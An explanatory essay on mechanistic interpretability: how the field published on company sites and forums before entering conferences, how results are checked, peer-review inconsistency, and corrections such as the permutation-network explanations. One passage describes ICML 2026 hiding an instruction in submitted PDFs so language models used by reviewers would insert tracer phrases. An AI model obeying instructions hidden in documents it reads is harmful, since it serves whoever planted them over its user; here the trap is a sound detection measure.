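# Publishing, error correction and coordination in mechanistic interpretability research

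## How mechanistic interpretability came to publish outside academia

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations of its internal parts. Engineers design the process that trains a network, but they do not write the procedure that the trained network follows. Training produces that procedure, encoded in millions or billions of numbers called weights. Researchers try to work out the procedure from the trained network, much as a programmer might try to recover readable source code from a compiled program.

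The name "mechanistic interpretability" dates from 2020. For about three years after that, most of the research appeared on company websites and internet forums, where no journal or conference decided what was published. By 2026 the field had a large presence at the main machine learning conferences, and the old view that it happens outside academia was about half right.

### An example and some terms

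A language model is a network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. Given the sequence A B A, where A and B stand for any two tokens, it tends to predict B, which completes the pattern A B A B. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field and its name, use this case to show what a mechanistic explanation looks like. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had published that explanation in 2022.

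The mechanism uses attention heads, components that carry information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. In a text where A is followed by B and then appears again at the end, one head in an early layer adds to each position a record of the token just before it, so the position that holds B is also marked "preceded by A". At the final A, a second head in a later layer, the induction head, attends to the earlier position with that mark and raises the probability of B as the next token. The mechanism does not depend on which tokens A and B are.

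"Preceded by A" is an example of a *feature*, a property of the input that a network represents internally. The network's activations, its internal values at any point, form a long list of numbers, or equivalently a point in a space with very many dimensions. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a survey of the field's methods, formally defines a feature as a direction in that space. The two heads and the connection between them form a *circuit*, a set of connected components that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. The survey represents the whole network as a graph G = (V, E), with components V and weighted connections E, and a circuit as a subgraph C = (V_C, E_C), where V_C ⊆ V and E_C ⊆ E.

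The usual way to test whether the early head really does this job is *activation patching*, which takes three runs of the model. In the clean run, the researcher feeds in A B A and stores the activations. In the corrupted run, the input is C B A, which removes the earlier A that led the model to predict B. In the patched run, the researcher feeds in C B A again but replaces one internal value, here the early head's output at the position of B, with the value stored from the clean run. If the prediction of B comes back, that output helps cause the behaviour, and the size of the recovery measures how much.

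A *probe* takes less work but gives weaker evidence. The researcher collects activations h from many inputs, labels each with a property y (such as whether the token was preceded by A), and trains a simple classifier g to predict y from h. High accuracy on new examples shows that the activations contain information about y, but not that the model uses it.

Even the induction head is only a partial explanation by some standards. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that some researchers now want a complete causal path from input to output. That would also require explaining how the model recognises that its input is a repeating pattern, and how attending to an earlier token leads to a prediction. Competent people can disagree about when such a result is finished, which matters in a field that has often published without referees.

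### Peer review and academic rewards

In peer review, a journal or conference sends a paper to independent experts and decides, partly on their advice, whether to accept it. This keeps out some weak work and gives authors outside criticism. Acceptance also publicly certifies the paper for readers, funders and hiring committees who cannot judge the work themselves. Computer scientists rely more on conferences than on journals for peer review. The most important conferences for mechanistic interpretability are ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR, which cover machine learning in general, and ACL and EMNLP, which cover natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language.

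Academic careers depend on that certification. Accepted papers and their citations help researchers win doctoral places, academic jobs and grants, and the jobs and grants fund further papers. A blog post usually does little for an academic career, however many people read it. Researchers paid by a company or funded by a charity have less reason to care about certification.

Publishing before review is normal throughout machine learning. Most researchers put a preprint on arXiv, an open online repository, and submit the same paper to a conference. Early mechanistic interpretability was different because researchers published much of their work without posting it to arXiv or submitting it to a conference.

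### From Distill to the forums

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". It first appeared in public in the Circuits thread, a series of articles that he and other researchers at OpenAI published between March 2020 and April 2021 on Distill, an online machine learning journal known for interactive diagrams. The articles dealt with networks that classify images, and their approach was new within computer vision. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Olah chose the term to distinguish this approach from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that mattered most to a classification and which other researchers had begun to distrust.

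Distill went on hiatus in 2021, with its volunteer editors worn out, and several people from the Circuits thread moved to Anthropic. In December 2021 they opened a successor, the Transformer Circuits Thread, on its own website. A company team now chose the questions, did the experiments and ran the outlet. The research also moved from image models to transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, and the induction head report followed in March 2022.

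When mechanistic interpretability moved to language models, an older academic community, NLP interpretability, was already studying their internals. Its members had used probes since about 2016 and had held their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, since November 2018, and ACL had given the subject a conference track in July 2020. Even activation patching had academic roots. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first use on neural networks to work in 2020 by Vig and colleagues and by Geiger and colleagues. It was therefore never accurate to describe the methods as coming from outside academia, and the newcomers' failure to cite this older work started a dispute over credit.

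A community formed around the Anthropic papers. Many of its members came from outside NLP, some from outside machine learning, and had been drawn in by arguments that advanced AI might threaten human survival. They already had two main forums: LessWrong, where people had long discussed the dangers of AI, and its sister site the Alignment Forum, which carries research on making AI systems safe. Others met on Discord and Slack. Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that until mid-2023 most mechanistic interpretability research circulated through these channels or at invitation-only workshops, and rarely reached arXiv or an academic venue. Some members opposed publication on principle because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Many NLP researchers did not know that the forum discussions existed.

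That finding is a judgement by two researchers who know the academic side best, and nobody appears to have checked it with a count. But *From Insights to Actions* (2024), a study of how interpretability has influenced NLP, reports something similar. Its citation graph contains more than 185,000 papers, starting from everything that ACL and EMNLP published from 2018 to 2023, yet the study acknowledges that the graph misses a "vast amount" of mechanistic work on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and Anthropic's blog. Its survey of 138 people in NLP partly filled this gap, because respondents named several of the missing posts.

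Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science, a large index of scholarly publications, for "mechanistic interpretability" and found three publications for 2022, nine for 2023 and 23 for 2024. They attribute the low numbers partly to researchers publishing on blogs and forums, which the index does not cover, and partly to authors who do relevant work without using the label. The 2024 figure is certainly far too low as a measure of activity, since a single workshop that summer accepted four times as many papers.

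### Into the conferences

The first academic conference papers that their authors described as mechanistic interpretability appeared at ICLR in 2023, according to a timeline Saphra and Wiegreffe made for a talk. The following year, *mechanistic interpretability workshop happening at icml 2024* (2024), a post on the Alignment Forum, announced what it called the first academic workshop on the subject. The post described the workshop as a "lagging indicator" of the field's growing legitimacy, which seems right. Tellingly, the call for academic papers went out on the forum.

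A workshop is a one-day meeting attached to a large conference, with its own reviewers and usually a lower standard for acceptance. The ICML 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024), held in Vienna that July, used double-blind review, in which reviewers and authors don't know each other's identities. Reviewers judged originality, technical strength and relevance, and did not have to read the appendices. The workshop was also non-archival, so accepted papers did not enter permanent proceedings and their authors could still submit them to a full conference. The organisers accepted 93 papers and gave the second prize to a group that included researchers at Saarland University. They wrote on their website that industry and academia still pursued relatively separate threads of work, each with its own notation and terminology.

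The workshop has grown very fast since then. Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026), programme chairs of the third edition, give submission figures for all three in *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*. The first, at ICML 2024, received 143 submissions, which means it accepted about 65% of them. The second, at NeurIPS in December 2025, received 320, and Lee and Arcuschin Moreno put its attendance at over 600 in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, their proposal for the third. The third, at ICML 2026 in Seoul, received 801. The conference had given it space for roughly 200 posters in the hall, so when a paper was good enough but there was no room for it, the chairs accepted it as a virtual poster.

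The rise from 143 to 801 in two years does not mean that research in the field grew more than fivefold, partly because the workshop's rules changed. The 2024 workshop refused papers that a peer-reviewed conference had already accepted. The call for the third edition, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), welcomed papers already accepted at ICML and papers under review at NeurIPS. Some of the 801 are therefore also counted at other venues.

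Another reason is that papers have become much easier to produce. Arditi and colleagues report that single-author papers rose from about 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24% in 2026, or from about 13 papers to about 190. That accounts for more than a quarter of the total increase in submissions. One person was first author on six submissions. The chairs' AI-text detector flagged papers by single authors and by repeat first authors as machine-written more often than average. The chairs rejected 59 submissions before review for incomprehensible abstracts or egregious fabricated references. They think AI tools probably explain a significant part of the growth, alongside a real expansion of the field, and they do not try to separate the two.

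Counts from the full conferences are patchier. For ICLR 2025, a member of the community, Alice Rigg, skimmed about 4,000 submission titles by keyword and listed well over a hundred that looked relevant. She counted submissions, not acceptances, and her keywords included terms as broad as "scaling law" and "feature". *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a survey of interpretability research, found that about 12% of the papers it classified were mechanistic, and that the approach was common within NLP but rare in other fields. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe how NLP researchers adopted the "mechanistic" label once it began to attract students and grants, so part of any rise in papers with that label comes from older lines of work under a new name.

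At ICLR 2025, Patrick Leask, Noura Al Moubayed and colleagues presented a critical study of sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. The paper appears on AI Forensics' *Mechanistic Interpretability* page. In 2026, ICML gave a spotlight to an interpretability method for transformers by Min Xue and Artur Andrzejak. According to Heidelberg University's *ICML 2026* (2026), the conference received 23,918 submissions, and spotlights make up the top 2.2%.

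Saphra and Wiegreffe observed in 2024 that mechanistic interpretability researchers had begun to engage with general machine learning conferences but still passed over the specialised NLP tracks and BlackboxNLP, despite invitations. An ACL policy on preprints had deterred some of them until ACL dropped it. The mechanistic and NLP interpretability communities have mixed somewhat since then. The NeurIPS (2025) programme lists Wiegreffe as an organiser of that year's mechanistic interpretability workshop, and the 28 full papers on BlackboxNLP's 2025 *Accepted Papers* list include a benchmark for sparse autoencoders.

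### Who does the work

No one appears to have published a count of the field's papers by type of employer. The nearest substitute is the author list of a long review, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, January 2025), which gives affiliations for 29 people. Nine worked at universities, including MIT, Northeastern, Harvard, Tel Aviv and Melbourne. Seven worked at companies: three at Anthropic, two at Google DeepMind, and one each at the smaller firms Goodfire and Leap Laboratories. The other 13 belonged to non-profits, training programmes or independent research groups, such as EleutherAI, FAR AI and Timaeus.

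This is a list of invited contributors, not a representative sample. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, put the review together and supplied six of the 13. Without them, the three groups have nine, seven and seven contributors. Other lists have a different balance. For example, five of the seven organisers of the ICML 2024 workshop had university posts. It seems safe to say that universities, companies and non-profits all do a substantial share of the work, but the proportions are uncertain.

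The categories also overlap. Mor Geva, one of those organisers, was an assistant professor at Tel Aviv University and a visiting researcher at Google. Students and career-changers move between all three categories. Many of them enter through MATS, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors for about ten weeks of research. MATS became an independent non-profit in 2024, and one scholar from that summer's cohort later co-founded Decode Research, an interpretability organisation. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the programme as a key point of entry for people from outside machine learning, and note that charities linked to effective altruism have put millions of dollars into grants for the field. A beginner could therefore get training, a stipend and an audience without joining a university.

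People with no institution are the hardest group to count, because the author of a single-author paper may still belong to an institution and forum posts often list no affiliation. Academic publishing is also slightly harder for them. The ICML 2024 workshop took submissions only through OpenReview, a website that manages peer review. It warned that anyone without an institutional email address might wait up to two weeks for an OpenReview account, which they wouldn't need to post on a forum.

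"Outside academia" is now an outdated description of where the field publishes. Hundreds of researchers a year submit mechanistic work to academic venues with anonymous reviewers, and some of it ranks near the top of the largest conferences. The description remains partly true of who does the work, since much of the field's staff and money is in companies and non-profits. It also holds for some of the most influential results. Anthropic was still publishing on its own Transformer Circuits site in 2026, and Saphra and Wiegreffe describe how its 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders set off a flurry of follow-up work without first going through a conference.

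Much of the discussion has also stayed on forums. When Arditi and colleagues analyzed the large number of machine-written submissions to their peer-reviewed workshop, they published the analysis on a personal website and on LessWrong. In the comments, someone from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a peer-reviewed journal with the same problem, explained its new annual limit on submissions per author.

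## How results are checked before they are published

Researchers can publish a new result in mechanistic interpretability as an article on a company's website, a forum post or a conference paper. These routes differ in who sees the draft, what power those people have over it, and what record remains of their opinions.

### A company research thread

When someone at an AI company drafts a paper, colleagues check the research, and staff from other departments check what its release would mean for the company. In *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a feature on the AI news site Transformer, a former OpenAI employee described the second group as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff. They searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications, and most of their comments were about appearances rather than rigour. They could also refuse to clear a paper, and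 the employee said that people avoided some projects because they expected a refusal. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI would become were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides.

This is anonymous testimony about one company, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind may treat interpretability papers differently. A more general weakness of internal review is that outsiders cannot see it. Readers of a paper on a company's website do not learn what colleagues objected to, what the authors changed in response, or which results the company held back.

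Anthropic added a more visible check to some of its papers. For *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), its researchers invited comments from several outsiders with whom they had discussed early results, and published them with replies at the end of the article on the Transformer Circuits Thread. The idea came from the original Circuits thread and from Distill, which had experimented with discussion articles.

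The article is about superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The smallest case has two features, x₁ and x₂, each zero or positive, and one dimension. The network compresses the features into one number, h = W₁x₁ + W₂x₂. It then reconstructs each feature i as ReLU(Wᵢh), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. These formulas leave out a constant term. If W₁ = 1 and W₂ = −1, a positive h represents x₁ and a negative h represents x₂, so one number can represent both features if they rarely occur together.

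Tom McGrath of DeepMind reproduced two sections of the experiments and then solved this two-feature case exactly. He found a solution the authors had missed, with W₁ ≈ W₂ ≈ 1/√2, in which the network reconstructs each feature as the average of the two, (x₁ + x₂)/2. This happens when both features are important and usually present. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, reproduced every plot in the same two sections. He also found that the conditions for superposition looked quite different with other activation functions (the non-linear step, here ReLU).

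At least six of the comments report successful replications, a check that few conference reviewers would carry out. All the replications used the same kind of toy model and artificial data as the original. One came from two researchers at OpenAI, and the Anthropic authors replied that it made their more surprising findings less likely to be the result of a bug in their own code.

The commenters, however, could not require changes to the article or delay its release, and the authors chose whom to ask. Six successful replications are good evidence for these results, but they don't show what Anthropic would have published if one had failed. The experiments also took little compute to repeat because the networks were tiny. Outsiders could not have replicated a result about Claude, because only Anthropic can examine its weights.

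The Transformer Circuits Thread also carries work that has had much less checking. Anthropic's interpretability team publishes short updates there on developing ideas, including some that will become papers and some that it never expects to write up. In the July issue of *Circuits Updates* (2023), the team asked readers to treat the results "like those of a colleague sharing some thoughts or preliminary experiments" at a lab meeting, not as a mature paper. The September issue of *Circuits Updates* (2025) opens with the same request. It also lists Joshua Batson as editor of an item by two other team members, so at least some updates have a second reader.

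*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) uses an intermediate grade, "informal note", for a set of preliminary findings. Such labels show readers how much weight researchers put on their own results. But readers who learn of a result from a citation will not know that unless the citation includes the label.

### A forum post

Anyone can post on LessWrong. Moderators look over a newcomer's first post, but they do not referee research, so whether anyone checks a draft depends on whom the author knows.

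Participants in a training programme such as MATS have a mentor who can follow a project from the start, look at the code and the failed experiments, ask for another control, and advise them not to publish yet, whereas a conference reviewer sees only the finished paper. But mentors differ in how much time they give and how closely they look, and readers of the post have no record of what the mentor asked for. Programmes also select people before there is any research to check. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, and it now rejects nearly as large a share of applicants as Harvard.

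The Alignment Forum, too, screens authors more than papers. To become a member, a researcher must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and a job in AI alignment is not enough. The suggested way to do this is to post a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong. Members can then publish without having each post approved. The forum's founders decided in 2018 that an online forum could provide faster and more comprehensive peer review than a conference or journal.

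In practice, that review begins when the post goes up. Readers vote it up or down, and votes from users with a high score on the site count for more. The total affects how many people see the post. A vote doesn't include reasons, and people vote for work that interests them as well as work they have checked.

Comments can be much more detailed. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the company Conjecture, posted early results from sparse autoencoders, which they had tested on artificial data where they knew the true features. In an exchange that is still public, one commenter, after a discussion with their team, asked why the researchers had chosen the assumptions behind this data and suggested comparing it with activations from a real model. The commenter also argued that the ratio of features to dimensions made the task too easy, then withdrew part of that objection in an edit.

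The authors did not have to answer, and the post stayed up whatever they said, but they did help. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, a later forum post, reports a successful repeat of the experiments on artificial data. The replicators thanked Sharkey for answering questions, and published their own code because Conjecture's was proprietary. Conference reviewers could have asked for code, but a company could still have declined to release it.

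LessWrong also has a second, slower check, an annual review that began in late 2019 with posts from 2018. Users nominate posts from the previous calendar year, write assessments of them and vote on which have held up. By then, other people may have tried to build on a result and learned things about it that no reviewer could have known before publication. However, the review covers every subject on the site, and a post gets no assessment unless someone nominates it. A post that does poorly in the vote is not retracted as a result.

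### A conference paper

A conference assigns each paper to reviewers whom its authors did not choose. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues describe how this worked at NeurIPS 2021, where they were programme chairs. Authors submitted anonymous papers by 28 May. By early August, 99.7% of submissions had at least three reviews. Authors had a week to respond, then the reviewers discussed the paper and kept exchanging comments with the authors. An area chair, who oversees the reviewers of a group of papers, recommended a decision. Senior area chairs and the programme chairs settled the difficult cases, and authors heard the outcome on 28 September.

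Reviewers can ask for new experiments, missing citations or weaker claims, and authors who ignore them risk rejection. A rejected paper loses only the conference's endorsement. It may already be on arXiv, and its authors can submit it elsewhere. In 2021, NeurIPS published the reviews of accepted papers but kept those of rejected papers private unless the authors chose otherwise, so readers usually couldn't see the criticism that led to a rejection. ICLR publishes more of its reviews, which gives readers a fuller record than they get for most company articles.

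Reviewers rarely rerun the experiments. On the 2021 NeurIPS review form, they gave a summary, an assessment, a score, a confidence rating and the hours they had spent, but the form had no field for whether they had run the code. The middle of the five confidence ratings was "fairly confident", and its description included the statement that details "were not carefully checked". Authors reported on a checklist whether they had supplied code and data, which makes the work easier to repeat later but doesn't show that anyone has repeated it.

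Many mistakes in mechanistic interpretability would be invisible in a finished paper. A reviewer can notice that a claim about a circuit rests on too few examples or lacks a null baseline, but a bug in the activation patching code would normally show up only if someone ran the code.

### Two committees, one paper

NeurIPS has twice tested how much a decision depends on which reviewers a paper gets. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as programme chairs in 2014 and revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and the two disagreed on the other 43 (25.9%).

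In 2021, Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 882 papers. They sent two copies of each paper to separate committees of reviewers and area chairs, who did not know about the duplication. The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%. Each committee accepted about 22.7% of the papers, and if both had chosen at random at that rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1% (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). The process was therefore better than chance but far from consistent. On average, a committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted and accepted 14.9% of those that the other rejected.

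Much of this disagreement is about taste. Cortes and Lawrence modelled the score that reviewer j gave to paper i as

y_ij = f_i + b_j + ε_ij,

where f_i is the quality on which reviewers agree, b_j is the reviewer's general generosity, and ε_ij is that reviewer's particular opinion of the paper. After removing general generosity, they found that shared quality and individual opinion each accounted for about half of the variation. Among accepted papers, scores did not predict later citations. Among rejected papers they did, and Cortes and Lawrence concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but poor at identifying good ones. Citations measure influence, which is only loosely related to whether a paper is correct.

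The 2021 experiment provides more direct evidence about correctness. When the chairs asked committee members why they had disagreed, 48% of the responses described the paper as borderline. But in some cases one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or close earlier work. The chairs eventually rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because of flaws they considered fatal. In an ordinary year, a paper like those could have been published if it had been assigned to the more lenient committee. The experiment could not count errors that both committees missed.

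The committees may also have disagreed more or less than they otherwise would have, because some authors put more effort into answering the reviews of whichever copy had the better scores.

Growth in submissions does not seem to have made decisions much more arbitrary, at least up to 2025. The 2021 results were similar to those of 2014, although submissions had risen more than fivefold. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used public scores from 36,113 ICLR papers to simulate what a second committee would have decided in each year from 2017 to 2025. The estimated disagreement was 20–25%, with no robust trend. This is an exploratory preprint by one independent researcher, and when Huang tested the method against the 2021 experiment, it somewhat overstated how consistent committees were.

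### Reviewers in 2025 and 2026

The conferences have since come under much more strain. In *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the NeurIPS chairs report that submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. They recruited 20,518 reviewers and acknowledged that recruiting on this scale made it more likely that inexperienced people would handle a paper. ICML's submissions roughly doubled, from 12,107 in 2025 to about 24,000 in 2026, according to *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026). At ACL Rolling Review, the shared review system for computational linguistics, the editors wrote in *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* that some cycles brought in more good-faith papers than the system could handle.

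Conferences now require authors to review. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explain in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that authors had to nominate a qualified reviewer for each submission, and that anyone submitting four or more papers had to serve in some role. ICML could reject all the papers of a reviewer who neglected the job. This threat can get reviews in on time, but it is less likely to make a reluctant reviewer read carefully. The NeurIPS chairs noticed that some reviewers raised their scores just to end an exchange with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in private discussion. A raised score may therefore reflect a wish to end the exchange rather than a better opinion of the paper.

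Some reviewers use a language model to write their reviews. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, classified 15,899 reviews submitted to ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half of all reviews. Reviews with more AI involvement tended to give higher scores. Pangram sells the detector that Emi used, so the figures need independent confirmation. In Pangram's test on reviews from 2022, the detector did not classify any human-written review as fully AI-generated.

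The programme chairs of ICLR (2026) ran all 76,139 reviews through two detectors of AI-generated text. They told area chairs which reviews both detectors had flagged as entirely AI-generated, and left the area chairs to judge the quality of those reviews.

ICML 2026 checked whether its reviewers were following its rules on language models. Some reviewers had agreed not to use them, while others could use them to understand papers and polish their writing. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) describes how the organisers hid an instruction in every submitted PDF that a language model would read but a person would not see. The instruction was to include in the review two phrases drawn at random from a list of 170,000. Staff then searched the reviews for those phrases and checked every match by hand.

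The trap caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people who had agreed to use no language model. ICML rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of those reviewers. The 1% is compatible with Emi's 21% because the trap mainly caught people who gave the PDF to a model and pasted in the result, many reviewers knew about it, and the count leaves out reviewers under the more permissive policy.

Language models can also improve reviews. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) summarises a study of more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, in which 27% of reviewers who received automated feedback revised their reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes how AAAI, another large AI conference, provided official AI reviews alongside the human ones that year. Participants rated the AI reviews well on technical points but saw them as a complement to human review.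 Careful use of these tools might eventually make checks such as running code more common. The undisclosed AI reviews that Emi counted differ because authors and area chairs believe that a human expert has read the paper.

ICLR 2026 also had a security failure during the discussion period, when someone exploited OpenReview to collect and release the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs for many of the submissions. Reports of collusion, threats and harassment followed. The chairs reset all scores to what they were before authors responded, stopped the discussion and gave every paper a new area chair, who had to estimate how the discussion would have ended. The chairs report that acceptances followed reviewers' opinions in much the same way as in earlier years, but authors still lost part of their discussion with reviewers.

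Conferences still catch some problems that forums and company websites may miss. ICLR's chairs ran an automated check for references to papers that do not exist, had at least three people look at each flagged submission, and rejected every paper with a confirmed fabrication.

In October 2025 arXiv also announced that its computer science section would take survey articles and position papers only if a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. Acceptance at a workshop would not normally be enough. Ordinary research papers could still be posted without peer review. arXiv's moderators had been receiving large numbers of surveys and position papers, which language models make easy to write. Conferences have been affected too. NeurIPS found that Pangram's detector gave 273 of the 969 submissions to its 2026 position paper track the maximum score, which means it detected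 AI-generated text in every part of the paper.

Mechanistic interpretability relies heavily on articles that set research agendas or criticise methods. The arXiv rule would now keep a review like *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (January 2025) off the site until a journal or conference accepted it. Authors who want a quick response to a similar article now have more reason to post it on a forum.

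### What speed and length are worth

The usual argument for skipping conferences is that they are slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in the rest of the world. That delay is a serious problem for people who expect dangerous AI systems within a few years.

But it is mainly an argument for publishing before review, and researchers can already do that by posting a preprint, which they can still submit to a conference. Researchers also have to write for reviewers and answer them, which takes more work. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons that safety researchers outside academia had given him for not publishing in machine learning venues, and only the last has much to do with time: they already worked with everyone they wanted to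 talk to, they did not know how to write machine learning papers, or they were too busy and nobody wanted to.

Length is a better argument for publishing on the web. The main machine learning conferences limit the body of a paper to roughly eight to ten pages, and reviewers often need not read the appendices. A web article can include all the experiments, interactive diagrams and a long comparison with earlier work. *Toy Models of Superposition*, for example, discusses neuroscience and compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, and includes its critics' mathematics. Determined readers can check more of the work this way, but busy readers may skip much of the extra material, and no one has agreed to read it all.

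Informal checking can be much better than conference review or almost absent. A prominent article may attract several replications, while a post by an unknown author may get a few votes and no comments. Conference review is less ambitious, but every paper is supposed to get written assessments from a few readers. Overloaded reviewers and machine-written reviews weaken this safeguard but do not eliminate it. Some researchers are planning an AI alignment journal that would pay reviewers to read papers closely.

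The guarantee matters most to authors without a reputation, who cannot count on well-known researchers to test their work, and to readers outside the field, who cannot easily tell whether experts have checked a post or ignored it.

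## How errors are found and corrected after publication

A published error keeps doing harm until the people who might rely on it learn about it. First, someone has to notice a problem, test whether it is real, and publish the finding. The original authors then accept, dispute or ignore it. Finally, people who come across the original result have to learn about the correction. Nobody is clearly responsible for telling them. Authors can post a revised version of an arXiv paper or edit a forum post, but they don't have to.

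Four well-known cases, all of which began in 2022 or 2023, went through these steps in different ways. They concern a network that combines permutations, a circuit in a language model, a method for testing features, and a network that plays a board game.

### Two explanations of one network

In February 2023, *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) claimed to explain how small networks combine permutations. ICML accepted the paper that year.

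A permutation is a rule for rearranging objects. Three objects have six permutations. One leaves everything in place, three swap two objects, and two move all three objects in a cycle. The network receives two permutations, a and b, and must output the permutation ab, which has the same effect as doing b and then a. The main experiments used five objects, which have 120 permutations and so give 14,400 possible inputs, but the explanations are easier to follow with three.

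Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the network multiplies matrices. If the three objects are placed at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each permutation is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which can be written as a 2 × 2 matrix ρ. On this account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), and its neurons multiply them to get ρ(ab). To score a possible answer c, the network computes the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c. If c is the right answer, this product is the identity matrix, which has the highest possible trace.

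In December 2023, Stander, Yu and colleagues studied the same kind of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found no matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where the matrix is a single number, 1 or −1. They concluded that the neurons respond to where individual objects end up.

When permutation b is applied and then a, the object in place 1 ends up in place 3 only if b moves it to the place that a sends to 3. Suppose places 1, 2 and 3 have the values −1, 0 and +1. The neuron's two inputs are the value of the place where b moves the object and minus the value of the place that a sends to 3. They add up to zero exactly when the two places match, so the neuron does not fire when the object ends up in place 3. If the sum is positive, the neuron fires and lowers the score of every answer that would put the object in place 3. A second neuron with the signs reversed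 does the same for negative sums.

Mathematicians call a set such as "all the permutations that move 1 to 3" a coset. There are nine such sets for three objects. The right answer is the only one that no neuron penalises. If each pair of neurons works as a clean on/off switch, an answer's score depends on how many objects it puts in the right place.

| Possible answer c | Number of such answers | Score from matrices (trace) | Score from cosets (objects in the right place) |
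|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong by a swap of two objects | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong by a cycle of all three | 2 | −1 | 0 |

The coset score is always exactly one more than the matrix score, so the two explanations rank the answers identically. Nobody could distinguish them using only the network's outputs.

That undermined some of the original evidence. Chughtai and colleagues had shown that the traces of just two kinds of matrix explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's 120 output scores, and that performance collapsed when they removed the components that were important under their theory. Stander and colleagues found that an explanation based on cosets fitted both results equally well. They could not replicate the other two pieces of evidence, which were that the network stored matrices in a lookup table and that its neurons multiplied them. The original paper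 already contained one sign of a problem. In the main group of neurons, the product ρ(ab) accounted for only 11.3% of the variance, and Chughtai and colleagues suggested that part of the remainder was a side effect of multiplying with a single ReLU.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects and searched all 156 possible subgroups for the one that best described each neuron. Most neurons took almost exactly the same value throughout each coset. The team then altered the networks to test their theory's predictions. One prediction was that replacing ReLU with the absolute value would help, because one neuron could then do what had taken two. Accuracy stayed at 100%, and the average loss (a measure of error) fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

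The original authors took the challenge well. In the acknowledgements, the team thanks Chughtai for helpful discussions and Nanda for telling them to "not hold back for fear of offending [him]". ICML accepted the new paper in 2024, a year after accepting the original, although the two papers give incompatible explanations.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) reconciled the two accounts that October in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. Both teams had found a real property of the neurons but had missed the structure that produces it. In the three-object case, this structure is the triangle's corners, which every matrix ρ moves onto one another. A neuron input that measures how far along some fixed line a particular corner lands can be calculated from the entries of the matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. It is also constant on cosets, as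 Stander and colleagues had observed, because it depends only on where that one corner goes. Wu and colleagues proved that an input with both properties must have this corner structure.

Their account also explained why, with five objects, networks in the original paper learned one kind of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another that looked equally complex. The corner structure for the more common kind has five points and needs at least 25 neurons, while the structure for the rarer kind has ten points and needs at least 100.

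Wu and colleagues then tested the explanations more strictly by using each one to build an idealised version of a trained network. They calculated how far the idealised network's score for the right answer exceeded its highest score for a wrong answer. They also calculated an upper limit on how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. Whenever the lead is larger than that limit, the real network must be right. The share of inputs for which this holds is a guaranteed minimum accuracy, and a good explanation should make it possible to calculate such a minimum faster than by trying every input.

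For all 100 networks, the coset explanation guaranteed only that accuracy was at least 0%. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, and computing the guarantee took about a third as long as trying every input. The new explanation guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks, and inspection showed that many of these did not fit it. Wu and colleagues therefore claim to understand only about half of the networks they trained. They also caution that a low guarantee is weak evidence against an explanation, because their calculation may have been too pessimistic.

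Their most worrying finding came from repeating Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset explanation could not be true. The results still seemed to support that explanation, so the original experiments could have come out much the same even if it had been wrong.

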